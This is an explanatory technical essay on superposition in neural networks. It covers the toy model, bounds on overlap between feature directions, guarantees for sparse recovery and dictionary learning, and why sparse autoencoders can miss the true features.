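# Training neural networks to have less superposition: methods, results and costs

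## What superposition is and what reducing it would mean

Superposition means that a neural network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, by using overlapping directions for different properties. The idea comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network is computing from its internal numbers, and it is a leading explanation of why those numbers are so hard to read. Most researchers who take the idea seriously start with a trained network and try to separate the overlapping properties. Others change the network's design or training to try to prevent some of the overlap.

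### The parts of a transformer

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way for a given text are called activations. The weights are numbers that stay fixed from one text to the next and determine how each layer turns its input into its output. Training adjusts the weights to lower the training loss, which measures how badly the network predicted the tokens that came next and doesn't take into account how easy the network is to understand.

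Each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that passes up through the layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as taking its input from the stream and adding its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting list and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which contain the neurons, work on each token separately. A neuron multiplies each entry of the stream by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

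The residual stream has far fewer dimensions, or entries, than there are neurons communicating through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons. In the same paper's example, at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, and any information they pass to later layers has to go through the stream.

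### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is French" or "this sentence mentions a dog". The term has been hard to define more precisely. After considering three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tentatively defined a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also require evidence that the model uses the feature. It has to predict the presence of a concept, and turning it up or down has to change the model's behaviour with respect to that concept.

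Most of the theory treats each feature as a direction. A list of m numbers is an arrow in a space of m dimensions, just as a list of two numbers is an arrow on a flat page. If feature i has the direction Wᵢ and, on some input, the value xᵢ (zero when the feature is absent), then the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers can often detect a concept, or push a model's behaviour towards it, along a single direction, which supports the hypothesis. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

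On a flat page, the arrows for two features can be at right angles. Each feature's reading is the dot product of the activation with its arrow, which measures how far the activation extends in that direction. Because the arrows are at right angles, the first feature contributes nothing to the reading of the second.

In two dimensions, a third feature can't be at right angles to both of the others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the natural arrangement, three arrows of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart. Any two of them have a dot product of −½, so when one feature is active at strength 1, the readings are 1 for that feature and −½ for each of the others. Those false readings are interference, the error that one active feature causes in the reading of another because their directions overlap. In this case, a ReLU sets the negative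 readings to zero, so the result is exact. But if all three features are active at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so no method of reading could distinguish this from the case where no feature is active.

Five features fit on the page as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows have a dot product of about 0.31, and all other pairs about −0.81. With one feature active, the five readings are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading before the ReLU also removes the two 0.31 readings, but it reduces the true reading from 1 to 0.69. Longer arrows can restore the true reading at one strength of the feature, but not at every strength.

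Superposition in the strict sense means that the number of features n exceeds the number of dimensions m. Elhage and colleagues express this using WᵀW, the matrix of all dot products between feature directions. The features are in superposition if this matrix has no inverse, which is always the case when there are more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues use a definition with two conditions: every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover all their values to within a stated tolerance. Two overlapping features in a space with many dimensions would also meet this definition, so Shi and colleagues separately measure whether the recoverable features outnumber the dimensions.

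### Why it matters that few features are active at once

The smallest example of superposition has two features and one dimension. Let h = x₁ − x₂, so that h is positive when only the first feature is active and negative when only the second is. The scheme fails only when both are active. If each feature is independently present at strength 1 with probability p, and otherwise absent, this happens with probability p², or once in ten thousand inputs when p = 0.01. The alternative is to give the dimension to one feature and ignore the other, which causes an error whenever the ignored feature is active. Shi and colleagues put the expected total error at 2p² for sharing the dimension and p for ignoring one feature, so at p = 0.01 sharing has one-fiftieth of the error.

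Many features of language are far rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, such as the researchers themselves, whose names presumably make up less than one in a million tokens. An enormous number of such features are useful to a model, and almost all of them are absent on any given token. Spaces with many dimensions also help, because they can fit a great many directions nearly at right angles, so each overlap does little harm. The harm grows when many features are active together and their small errors add up. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarises the regime as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. In symbols, this is k ≪ m ≪ n, where k is the number of features active at once, m is the number of neurons, taken as the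 dimensions, and n is the total number of features.

### The toy model

To see whether training would find such arrangements unaided, Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of n made-up features. Each one is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

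h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, and the same matrix, transposed, does the reading. Training chooses W and the biases b to make the squared differences between x and x′ small, counting some features as more important than others. For a single feature the output is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the signal, the sum is the interference from every other active feature, and a negative bias provides the subtraction that the pentagon arrangement requires. The set-up doesn't specify where the arrows point. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the trained network put the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with their arrows forming a pentagon.

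The model is useful because the experimenters chose its true features and so know what they are. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, and Elhage and colleagues themselves said it was very unclear what should carry over to real networks.

### Muddled neurons without superposition

Before there was a toy model of superposition, researchers had observed that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. A monosemantic neuron responds to only one. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire for both poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain all of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. Short explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 neurons, under 2% of the total.

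If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to represent several features, so superposition implies polysemanticity. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if a layer has two features and two neurons, and each feature's arrow lies along a different neuron's axis, both neurons are monosemantic. Shi and colleagues turn both arrows by 45 degrees, so the first feature becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the second (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron's value now depends on both features, which makes both neurons polysemantic. The dot product of the two arrows is still zero, so neither feature interferes with reading the other, and turning the arrows back restores the original exactly.

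Features in the residual stream normally don't line up with single entries. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights around it to compensate would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no particular reason to expect one entry to mean anything by itself. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. This gives features some reason to line up with neurons (a privileged basis) but doesn't guarantee that they will. The essay gives the example of a network with four neurons trained to multiply two numbers, x and y. It approximates (x + y)² and (x − y)² and takes the difference, which is proportional to xy. Someone testing one input at a time would find a neuron that fires when either x or y is large and might call it polysemantic, even though the layer has four neurons and the problem has only two dimensions.

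The confusion matters in practice because a method that lines features up with neurons can fix the rotated case completely without reducing superposition. The essay criticizes much of the research on "disentangled" representations for this reason, since that research assumes fewer underlying variables than dimensions and so excludes superposition from the start. Polysemantic neurons are also weak evidence of superposition, since they have other possible causes. The essay's author expects superposition to account for a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real models. That seems reasonable, but as Barez and colleagues point out, it remains a hypothesis for large language models.

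When features overlap, the effective connections between them overlap too. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the resulting spurious connections interference weights. An example is the weight of 0.31 between neighbouring features in the pentagon. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that even a perfect list of a model's features would leave these weights in place.

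### Untangling afterwards, or training differently

The main alternative to changing training is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation a into a much longer list of numbers fᵢ(a), none of them negative. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions dᵢ, each of length 1, plus a constant:

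â = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(a)dᵢ

Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λΣᵢfᵢ(a). The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises every active unit, which drives most of the fᵢ to zero on any one input. If the model's activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, the dᵢ should approximate that set.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million units, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Its reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. One unit represented the Golden Gate Bridge and responded to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. However, about 65% of the units never became active in a sample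 of ten million tokens. The team described the set of features it found as incomplete and had no rigorous way to check that they matched what the model computes.

An autoencoder has the considerable advantage of leaving the model's performance unchanged. But nobody knows in advance how many directions to look for, and the search begins only after training has packed the features in whatever way lowered the loss. Elhage and colleagues therefore also considered building models without superposition, or models with less of it, which would be easier to decode. They were motivated by safety, because if researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to argue that a dangerous kind of computation is absent, which testing on examples cannot establish.

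Barez and colleagues hold that ordinary network designs permit superposition but don't make it inevitable. Removing it would still probably make a model larger or less accurate. A model with more features than dimensions can escape superposition by gaining dimensions, which usually also requires more computation, or by dropping features, which reduces accuracy. In the toy model, a simple penalty on the hidden activations removes superposition by making the model drop features, and the loss rises. Elhage and colleagues expected the drawbacks to be large in real language models, because a network in superposition may be doing what would otherwise take a much larger one. They also thought designs that use only part of the network on each input might avoid some of these drawbacks. The question is whether training itself can produce cleaner representations in a useful model, and how much it would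 increase loss, size and computation.

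## How many features fit in a space, and how well they can be read out

Geometry limits how far any training method can reduce superposition. If a network represents n features in m dimensions and n is larger than m, some of the feature directions must overlap by at least a certain amount. The usual measure of this overlap is the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two feature directions. If each direction is drawn as an arrow of length 1, the cosine equals the dot product, so μ is the most that one feature at strength 1 can interfere with the reading of another. The coherence is zero for arrows at right angles, 0.5 for three arrows 120 degrees apart, and about 0.81 for the pentagon.

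### The smallest possible overlap

In 1974 Lloyd Welch published a lower limit on coherence:

μ ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1)))

The proof uses WᵀW, the n-by-n table of all dot products between feature directions. Each feature direction has length 1, so each diagonal entry is 1 and the diagonal adds up to n. That total equals the sum of the table's eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches space along certain directions. Because the feature directions lie in m dimensions, at most m eigenvalues are nonzero. If m numbers add up to n, their squares add up to at least n²/m, with equality when each number is n/m. The sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table. The diagonal contributes n to this sum, so the n(n − 1) off-diagonal entries, which are the overlaps, contribute at least n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m. The average squared overlap is therefore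 at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), and the largest overlap is at least the square root of that average.

An arrangement meets the limit exactly only if every pair of arrows overlaps by the same amount and the arrows fill the space evenly. Strohmer and Heath point out in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication* that with real numbers this requires n ≤ m(m + 1)/2, and that even then a suitable arrangement may not exist. For example, the formula gives 0.41 for five arrows in three dimensions, but the lowest achievable maximum overlap is 0.45. Five arrows in a plane can't meet the limit either, although three can. The pentagon has the smallest possible average squared overlap, 0.375, but its largest overlap is 0.81, above the formula's 0.61.

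Random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The lowest possible average for n features is very nearly (1 − m/n)/m, so when features greatly outnumber dimensions, a random arrangement is almost as good on average as the best one.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for this pattern in four families of open language models, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the language-model head, the final matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. This is good evidence that width controls overlap, but weak evidence that training spaces the directions carefully, because the overlap between random directions also falls as 1/m. The paper's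 toy models give stronger evidence of careful spacing. About m²/2 features, close to Strohmer and Heath's ceiling, ended up with vectors longer than 1, and the average squared overlap among them matched the Welch value. The remaining features had shorter vectors and larger overlaps.

### Exponentially many directions

The Welch limit approaches 1/√m as n grows and never exceeds it. If a network can tolerate somewhat more overlap than 1/√m, a very large number of directions will fit. The standard reference for this is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, which shows that a random projection into relatively few dimensions nearly preserves the distances within a set of points.

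Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a direct proof that many feature directions can fit in m dimensions with little overlap. The proof builds n vectors by setting each entry to +1/√m or −1/√m at random. The dot product of two such vectors is an average of m random values, each +1 or −1, and the chance that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2exp(−mμ²/2). There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than μ is below n²·exp(−mμ²/2). If this bound is at most 1, at least one choice of vectors has no such pair. So n can be as large as exp(mμ²/4), which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

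The number of directions that fit depends heavily on the permitted overlap, μ. In 1,000 dimensions the formula gives about 22,000 directions at μ = 0.2 and nearly six billion at μ = 0.3. At μ = 0.1 it gives only 12, which is useless because 1,000 directions fit at right angles. Doubling the dimensions squares the number, so 2,000 dimensions allow about 485 million directions at μ = 0.2.

The number of features a network can use also depends on how many are active at once and on the method used to read them out.

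### Reading each feature separately

The simplest method is a linear readout, which estimates each feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector called a probe. If the probe is the feature's own direction, the error is the sum of the interference from the other active features. When at most k features are active, with strengths between −1 and 1, this sum can't exceed kμ, where μ is the size of the largest overlap between any two feature directions. It gets that large only if every overlap has size μ and all the interference terms have the same sign. If the signs are random, the terms partly cancel. Their squares add up to at most kμ², so the typical error is about μ√k or less.

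The gap between k and √k greatly affects the width m that a network needs. With random directions, μ is about 1/√m, up to a logarithmic factor, so m must grow as k² to keep kμ small but only as k to keep μ√k small.

Garg and colleagues proved that the k² growth is nearly unavoidable if one fixed linear readout has to work for every possible set of k active features. A width proportional to k²·log n is enough, and a width proportional to (k²/log k)·log(n/k) is necessary. They had to allow for probes that differ from the feature directions. For example, the arrows for "cat" and "happy" may overlap, but a "cat" probe at right angles to the "happy" arrow ignores happiness completely. They even constructed readable sets of features in which every pair of directions is nearly parallel, by adding one long vector to all the directions and a different one to all the probes. High coherence therefore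 doesn't prove that features are hard to read. (If all the arrows and probes have lengths close to 1, this kind of construction is impossible.)

Choosing the probes freely doesn't remove the k² growth in the required m. The matrix of dot products between probes and features still has rank at most m, as WᵀW does. If m is too small for the permitted error ε, every large block of this matrix must contain a big off-diagonal entry. It follows by a counting argument that some probe responds to 2k other features by more than ε/k each in magnitude. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so activating those k features together pushes the error above ε.

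Such a combination may almost never occur in real text. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, worked out the typical case, where someone fixes the set of active features and draws the directions at random. Without other noise, the largest error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2n/δ)

This grows with k instead of k², but the result doesn't cover every set of features at once. A given network might read most combinations well and still fail on a few. Planning for the worst case is safer for an overseer who wants to catch one rare and dangerous combination.

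### Solving for all the features together

Sparse recovery uses the fact that few features are active. Given the activation and all n directions, it searches for the shortest list of active features that would produce that activation. Trying every list is infeasible, because there are nearly 5 × 10⁶⁶ ways to choose 16 features from 100,000. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling*, review the conditions under which the sparsest solution is unique and an efficient method can find it.

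The best-known efficient method is ℓ1 minimisation, also called basis pursuit. Among all lists of feature values that reproduce the activation, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. David Donoho and Michael Elad published a guarantee in 2003 that depends only on coherence. If the directions are known and there is no noise, ℓ1 minimisation recovers every feature value exactly whenever

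k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

To see why, let x be the true list, with k non-zero values, and let x + d be any other list that produces the same activation. Then d produces an activation of zero, so Σ dⱼWⱼ = 0. Taking the dot product with Wᵢ shows that |dᵢ| is at most μ times the sum of the other |dⱼ|, so no single entry makes up more than μ/(1 + μ) of d's sum of absolute values. The k positions where x is non-zero therefore hold at most kμ/(1 + μ) of that sum, which is less than half exactly when k < ½(1 + 1/μ). Adding d to x can reduce x's sum of absolute values only at those k positions, and the increase at the other positions is larger than any such reduction, so x has the smallest sum.

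The three arrows at 120 degrees have a coherence of 0.5, so the guarantee covers only one active feature. If two features are active at strength 1, the activation points exactly opposite the third arrow, and ℓ1 minimisation wrongly returns the third feature at strength −1, because that solution has a smaller ℓ1 norm. Requiring strengths to be nonnegative rules out that solution, and the minimisation then gives the right answer.

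Greedy methods can work about as well. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks the direction that best matches the activation, fits and subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. Tropp's *Greed is Good* gave a single condition that guarantees both this procedure and ℓ1 minimisation succeed. Tropp also introduced the cumulative coherence, which adds up the largest overlaps between one direction and several others instead of counting the single largest overlap several times.

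Simple thresholding, which reads each feature separately and keeps the large readings, can meet the same limit when all active features have equal strength. If k features are active at strength 1, an inactive feature reads at most kμ and an active one at least 1 − (k − 1)μ. A threshold fits between them when kμ < 1 − (k − 1)μ, which rearranges to k < ½(1 + 1/μ). When strengths differ, interference from stronger features can hide a feature of strength 0.1 from thresholding, but ℓ1 minimisation still recovers it exactly. ℓ1 minimisation also recovers the strengths, while thresholding only identifies which features are active. *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees for Estimating a Sparse Vector Under Random Noise* (Ben-Haim, Eldar and Elad, 2009) showed that, with random noise added, basis pursuit, matching pursuit and thresholding all come close to the accuracy of an oracle if few enough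 features are active.

Coherence guarantees are cautious because they look only at pairs. Since μ is about 1/√m at best when n is much larger than m, they can never cover more than about ½√m active features. In 2006 Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao, and separately Donoho, showed that random directions do far better. A width of

m ≈ C·k·log(n/k)

is enough for ℓ1 minimisation, where C is a constant that depends on the exact kind of guarantee. The proofs use a stronger condition called restricted isometry, which requires that W roughly preserve the length of every sparse list of values. If no two sparse lists end up close together, a decoder can tell them apart. The drawback is that restricted isometry concerns every small set of columns, so it is much harder to check than coherence, which takes only the pairwise dot products.

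Greedy recovery improves in a similar way. *Signal Recovery from Random Measurements via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (Tropp and Gilbert, 2007) showed that a number of random measurements proportional to k·ln n is enough for matching pursuit, where earlier results needed k². The directions also don't have to come from one particular random distribution. *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (2009) reports the same boundary between success and failure for random Fourier measurements as for Gaussian ones.

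### Why a single layer is closer to a linear readout

A neuron takes only one weighted sum of its inputs, so it reads the activation with a single probe. It can't correct its answer when two features explain the activation better than a third. Garg and colleagues proved that adding a bias and an increasing activation function does not remove the k² growth when the task is to tell whether each feature is present. An increasing function keeps readings in the same order, so if no threshold separates the inputs that contain a feature from those that don't, none will after the function is applied.

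On average, a layer with a ReLU still does better than a purely linear readout, although it can't recover as much as sparse recovery in the worst case. In the arrangement where two rare features share one dimension, Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU readout explains nearly all of it.

A network with several layers might be able to use features packed too densely for any single layer to read. Methods such as ℓ1 minimisation usually run as a series of passes that estimate the features, compute what the estimate leaves unexplained, and revise the estimate. Each pass resembles a layer, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement algorithms of this type. Nobody knows how far trained language models do this.

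Vompa also compared autoencoders that read an activation in one step with versions that refine the reading over several passes, with mixed results. On an image model, repeated passes raised the explained variance from 70% to about 76%. On Qwen3-4B, a language model, replacing the real activations with one-step reconstructions raised the loss by 0.100. The increase was 0.041 with 32 steps of matching pursuit, but 0.132 with 16 passes of iterative hard thresholding. Vompa attributes this to a few very strong features that dominate the language model's activations, which suits a method that subtracts the strongest feature first. A single step seems to miss some information, but more passes don't always recover it.

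The next layer can also read only a limited number of features. Garg and colleagues note that a layer has only as many probes as it has neurons. It therefore can't extract an exponentially large set of features one by one, so it must be doing something else with most of them.

### An example with 1,000 dimensions

Suppose a layer has m = 1,000 dimensions. The table gives the Welch limit for several numbers of features and the largest k that the coherence guarantee would cover if some arrangement met that limit.

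| Features (n) | Smallest possible μ | Active features covered (k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1,001 | 0.001 | 500 |
| 1,100 | 0.010 | 52 |
| 2,000 | 0.022 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 17 |
| 100,000 | 0.031 | 16 |

Cutting the number of features fiftyfold, from 100,000 to 2,000, lowers the minimum overlap only from 0.031 to 0.022 and raises the guarantee from 16 active features to 22. Most of the improvement comes as n approaches m, and the overlap reaches zero only when n ≤ m. A training method that removes most of a network's surplus features could therefore leave the remaining ones overlapping almost as much as before.

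These are best cases, and random directions do worse. Among 100,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the worst pair overlaps by about 0.2, which is six times the Welch limit. At that overlap, the coherence guarantee covers only two or three active features. With only 2,000 random directions, the worst overlap is still about 0.16.

For a linear readout of 100,000 random directions with a permitted error of ½, Vompa's formula allows seven active features at a 1% risk of failure. If the readout must work for every set of active features, the limit falls to two, based on Garg and colleagues' bound on random overlaps.

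Sparse recovery with random directions allows more features to be active at once, and the total number of features matters somewhat more. If C were 2, the formula m ≈ C·k·ln(n/k) would allow roughly 70 active features at n = 100,000 and roughly 230 at n = 2,000. Cutting the total fiftyfold would therefore more than triple the number of features that can be active together if they are read out with the full recovery procedure, but a single layer would gain much less.

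### What a trainer can change

Adding dimensions, which raises m, can reduce interference. When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the minimum overlap is about 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many dimensions. With 100,000 features, going from 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions lowers the minimum overlap from 0.031 to 0.015 and raises the number of active features covered by the coherence guarantee from 16 to 32. Eliminating superposition would take 100,000 dimensions.

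Keeping fewer features lowers n, but as the table shows, this barely reduces the minimum overlap until n is close to m. It may also lower k, since a dropped feature can't be active. This effect is small if the network drops its rarest features first, because the average number of active features is the sum of each feature's probability of being active, and rare features add little to that sum.

Making fewer features active at once lowers k without changing the feature directions. At the Welch limit for 100,000 features, going from 16 active features to 4 cuts the worst-case error from about 0.50 to 0.13 and the typical error from 0.13 to 0.06. Each activation becomes easier to read, but the network still has 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. Lower k also means that superposition adds less to the network's loss, which affects how many features the network keeps during training.

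Better spacing lowers μ, the worst overlap, at fixed n and m. In the example, it could lower μ from about 0.2 to 0.031 at best. It would barely change the average squared overlap, because random directions are already within 1% of the minimum. Better spacing can therefore protect against particular bad pairs, such as a harmless feature that often sets off a detector for a dangerous one, but it can't do much about the background noise from thousands of small overlaps.

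Rotating all the feature directions together to line them up with neurons doesn't change n, m, k or μ, so it doesn't change the amount of superposition. When n exceeds m, complete alignment would force at least two features to share a neuron and overlap completely. Elhage and colleagues call a representation partially aligned if each feature's direction involves only a few neurons. Partial alignment can make neurons easier to interpret.

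### Assumptions that may fail in real networks

All of these results assume that an activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions. Shi and colleagues cite evidence from language models that some concepts occupy several dimensions and some quantities vary along curves. The days of the week, for example, may form a circle, and it isn't obvious whether to count the circle as two directions, seven or something else. Anything the sum leaves out acts as noise, and Vompa's analysis suggests that the tolerable noise shrinks slowly as the number of features grows.

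The √k estimate also assumes that errors are as likely to be positive as negative, but real features are not independent. "Christmas" and "December" tend to occur together, so giving them similar directions makes each easier to read out when both are present. The same overlap causes an error on a phrase like "Christmas in July". Two features that never occur together can point in opposite directions with almost no interference. For correlated features, the arrangement with the lowest coherence isn't always the best, and μ alone is not enough to tell harmful overlaps from useful ones.

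A real network also has no definite number of features, n. The count depends on how finely someone divides concepts, such as whether "dog" is one feature or a separate one for each breed, and on how accurately a feature's value must be recoverable for it to count. This uncertainty has little effect on the minimum overlap, because the Welch limit hardly changes between 10,000 features and 100,000. It matters more for deciding whether a network has escaped superposition, which depends on whether n is above or below m. The number of active features, k, is uncertain as well. If an activation contains a few strong features and many weak ones, k depends on how weak a feature can be and still count as active.

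The recovery guarantees assume that the decoder is given every feature's direction. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls this assumption unrealistic for neural networks, where researchers have to infer the directions from the activations.

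## When features can be recovered after training

If researchers could reliably recover an ordinary network's features from its activations, they would have less reason to change its training. Dictionary learning attempts this. It arranges N activations as the columns of a matrix X, with one row for each of the m dimensions, and looks for two matrices whose product is close to X:

X ≈ DA

The n columns of the dictionary D are the feature directions. Each column of A is a code, which lists the feature values for one activation and should be mostly zeros. Sparse recovery solves for A given D, while dictionary learning solves for both.

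Bruno Olshausen and David Field posed this problem in 1996, in a study of how the visual cortex might represent images. They described patches of natural photographs as sparse sums of learned patterns, and many of the patterns turned out to be small striped filters like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Their method minimises

Σᵢ (‖xᵢ − Daᵢ‖² + λ‖aᵢ‖₁)

where the second term is the sum of the absolute values in the code. It alternates between two steps, finding sparse codes for the current dictionary and then refitting the dictionary to those codes. A sparse autoencoder has the same objective but replaces the search for codes with an encoder that computes them in one pass.

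### When only one dictionary fits

A close fit doesn't show that D contains the true features. For any invertible matrix M, DA equals (DM)(M⁻¹A), so without sparsity there are infinitely many equally good dictionaries. Sparsity rules out most of them, because M⁻¹A usually has few zeros. The order and scale of the features always remain ambiguous, because reordering the features along with their values, or doubling a direction while halving its values, leaves DA unchanged. In this field, "unique" therefore means unique up to order and scale (including sign).

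If only one feature is active at a time, the activations lie along one line per feature, and each line gives that feature's direction. If two are active at a time, each activation lies in the plane spanned by the directions of its two features. The plane for features 1 and 2 meets the plane for features 1 and 3 along the direction of feature 1, so identifying the planes is enough to find the directions.

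Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein turned this idea into a theorem in 2006. It requires that no two different lists of at most k active features produce the same activation, which is called the spark condition. The coherence guarantee k < ½(1 + 1/μ) ensures this, because ℓ1 minimisation couldn't recover the true list if two lists shared an activation. The theorem also requires exactly k active features in every sample, and at least k + 1 samples in general position for every possible set of k features. With n features in total, that comes to at least (k + 1)·(n choose k) samples, or about 8 × 10⁶⁷ for 100,000 features with 16 active.

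The 2006 theorem requires any rival dictionary and its codes to meet the same conditions. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) removes that requirement. If the true dictionary meets the spark condition, and the samples are random and cover every set of k features, then any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with k-sparse codes is the true one. The paper illustrates this with image patches that a random projection compressed to half their dimensions. The dictionary learned from the compressed patches looked like noise, but correlating its codes with the original patches recovered the striped filters.

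### When an efficient method can find it

These theorems don't provide a practical way to find the dictionary, and no collection of text contains every combination of 16 features. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) showed in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* that far fewer samples are enough when there are as many features as dimensions and D is invertible. In that case, each row of A, which gives one feature's values across all the samples, is a weighted sum of the rows of X. Mixing two features' rows generally produces more non-zero entries than either row has, so the sparsest such sums are the individual features' rows.

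Under their random model, about n log n samples are enough to make the answer unique. Every feature must appear in at least one sample, which already takes about that many samples when features are very rare. Their efficient algorithm needs about n² log² n samples and at most about √n features active on average. It has no coherence condition, so the directions can be far from perpendicular. When neurons are polysemantic but there is no superposition, recovery after training therefore has a strong guarantee, at least for data without noise.

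*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) gives an algorithm for the case with superposition. The algorithm compares pairs of activations. If two activations have no active feature in common, their dot product is a sum of small overlaps that mostly cancel, so a large dot product indicates a shared feature. The algorithm uses these comparisons to identify which activations contain each feature. The activations in each group vary most along the shared feature's direction, which gives a first estimate that later rounds refine.

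The table compares the four results, leaving out constants.

| Result | Condition on directions | Active features | Sufficient samples | Efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | Spark condition, for rivals too | Exactly k | (k + 1)·(n choose k) | No |
| Hillar and Sommer | Spark condition | At most k | (k + 1)·(n choose k) | No |
| Spielman and colleagues | n = m, invertible | √n | n² log² n | Yes |
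| Arora and colleagues | Coherence μ, n > m allowed | 1/(μ log m), and below √n | (n²/k² + nk²) log n | Yes |

For 100,000 features with 16 active, the last formula gives about 740 million samples, which a language model can easily supply. The limit on active features is lower than the coherence guarantee for known directions by only a logarithmic factor, but that factor matters in spaces with few dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, 1/(μ log m) is below 5 even when μ is at the Welch limit.

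The other conditions fit language less well. Arora and colleagues assume that all features are active about equally often and that none is ever only weakly active. They also assume that pairs and triples of features occur together at most a constant factor more often than chance. A second version of their theorem allows stronger correlations, but only if the number of active features stays below roughly the fourth root of the number of dimensions.

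### Why an autoencoder can miss the true dictionary

Even if the true dictionary is unique, a sparse autoencoder may not find it. One obstacle is its single-layer encoder, which computes only one weighted sum per unit. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that when features outnumber dimensions and two or more can be active at once, a one-step encoder can't return the right code for every sparse combination, even where sparse recovery could.

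Wrong codes also affect the directions, because training fits the decoder to whatever codes the encoder produces. In a synthetic test by O'Neill and colleagues, with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 active, full sparse coding matched the true values and directions about 10% better than an autoencoder. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap closes only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough.

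Training can also get stuck. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two features at right angles and an autoencoder with two units, only one of which may be active at a time. Suppose one unit responds to both features and outputs their average, while the other never activates. Neither the active unit's encoder weights nor the decoder can be improved while the other is held fixed, and the inactive unit receives no training signal. Tang and colleagues prove that such traps are common and found that restarting inactive units in new directions lowered the final loss on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model.

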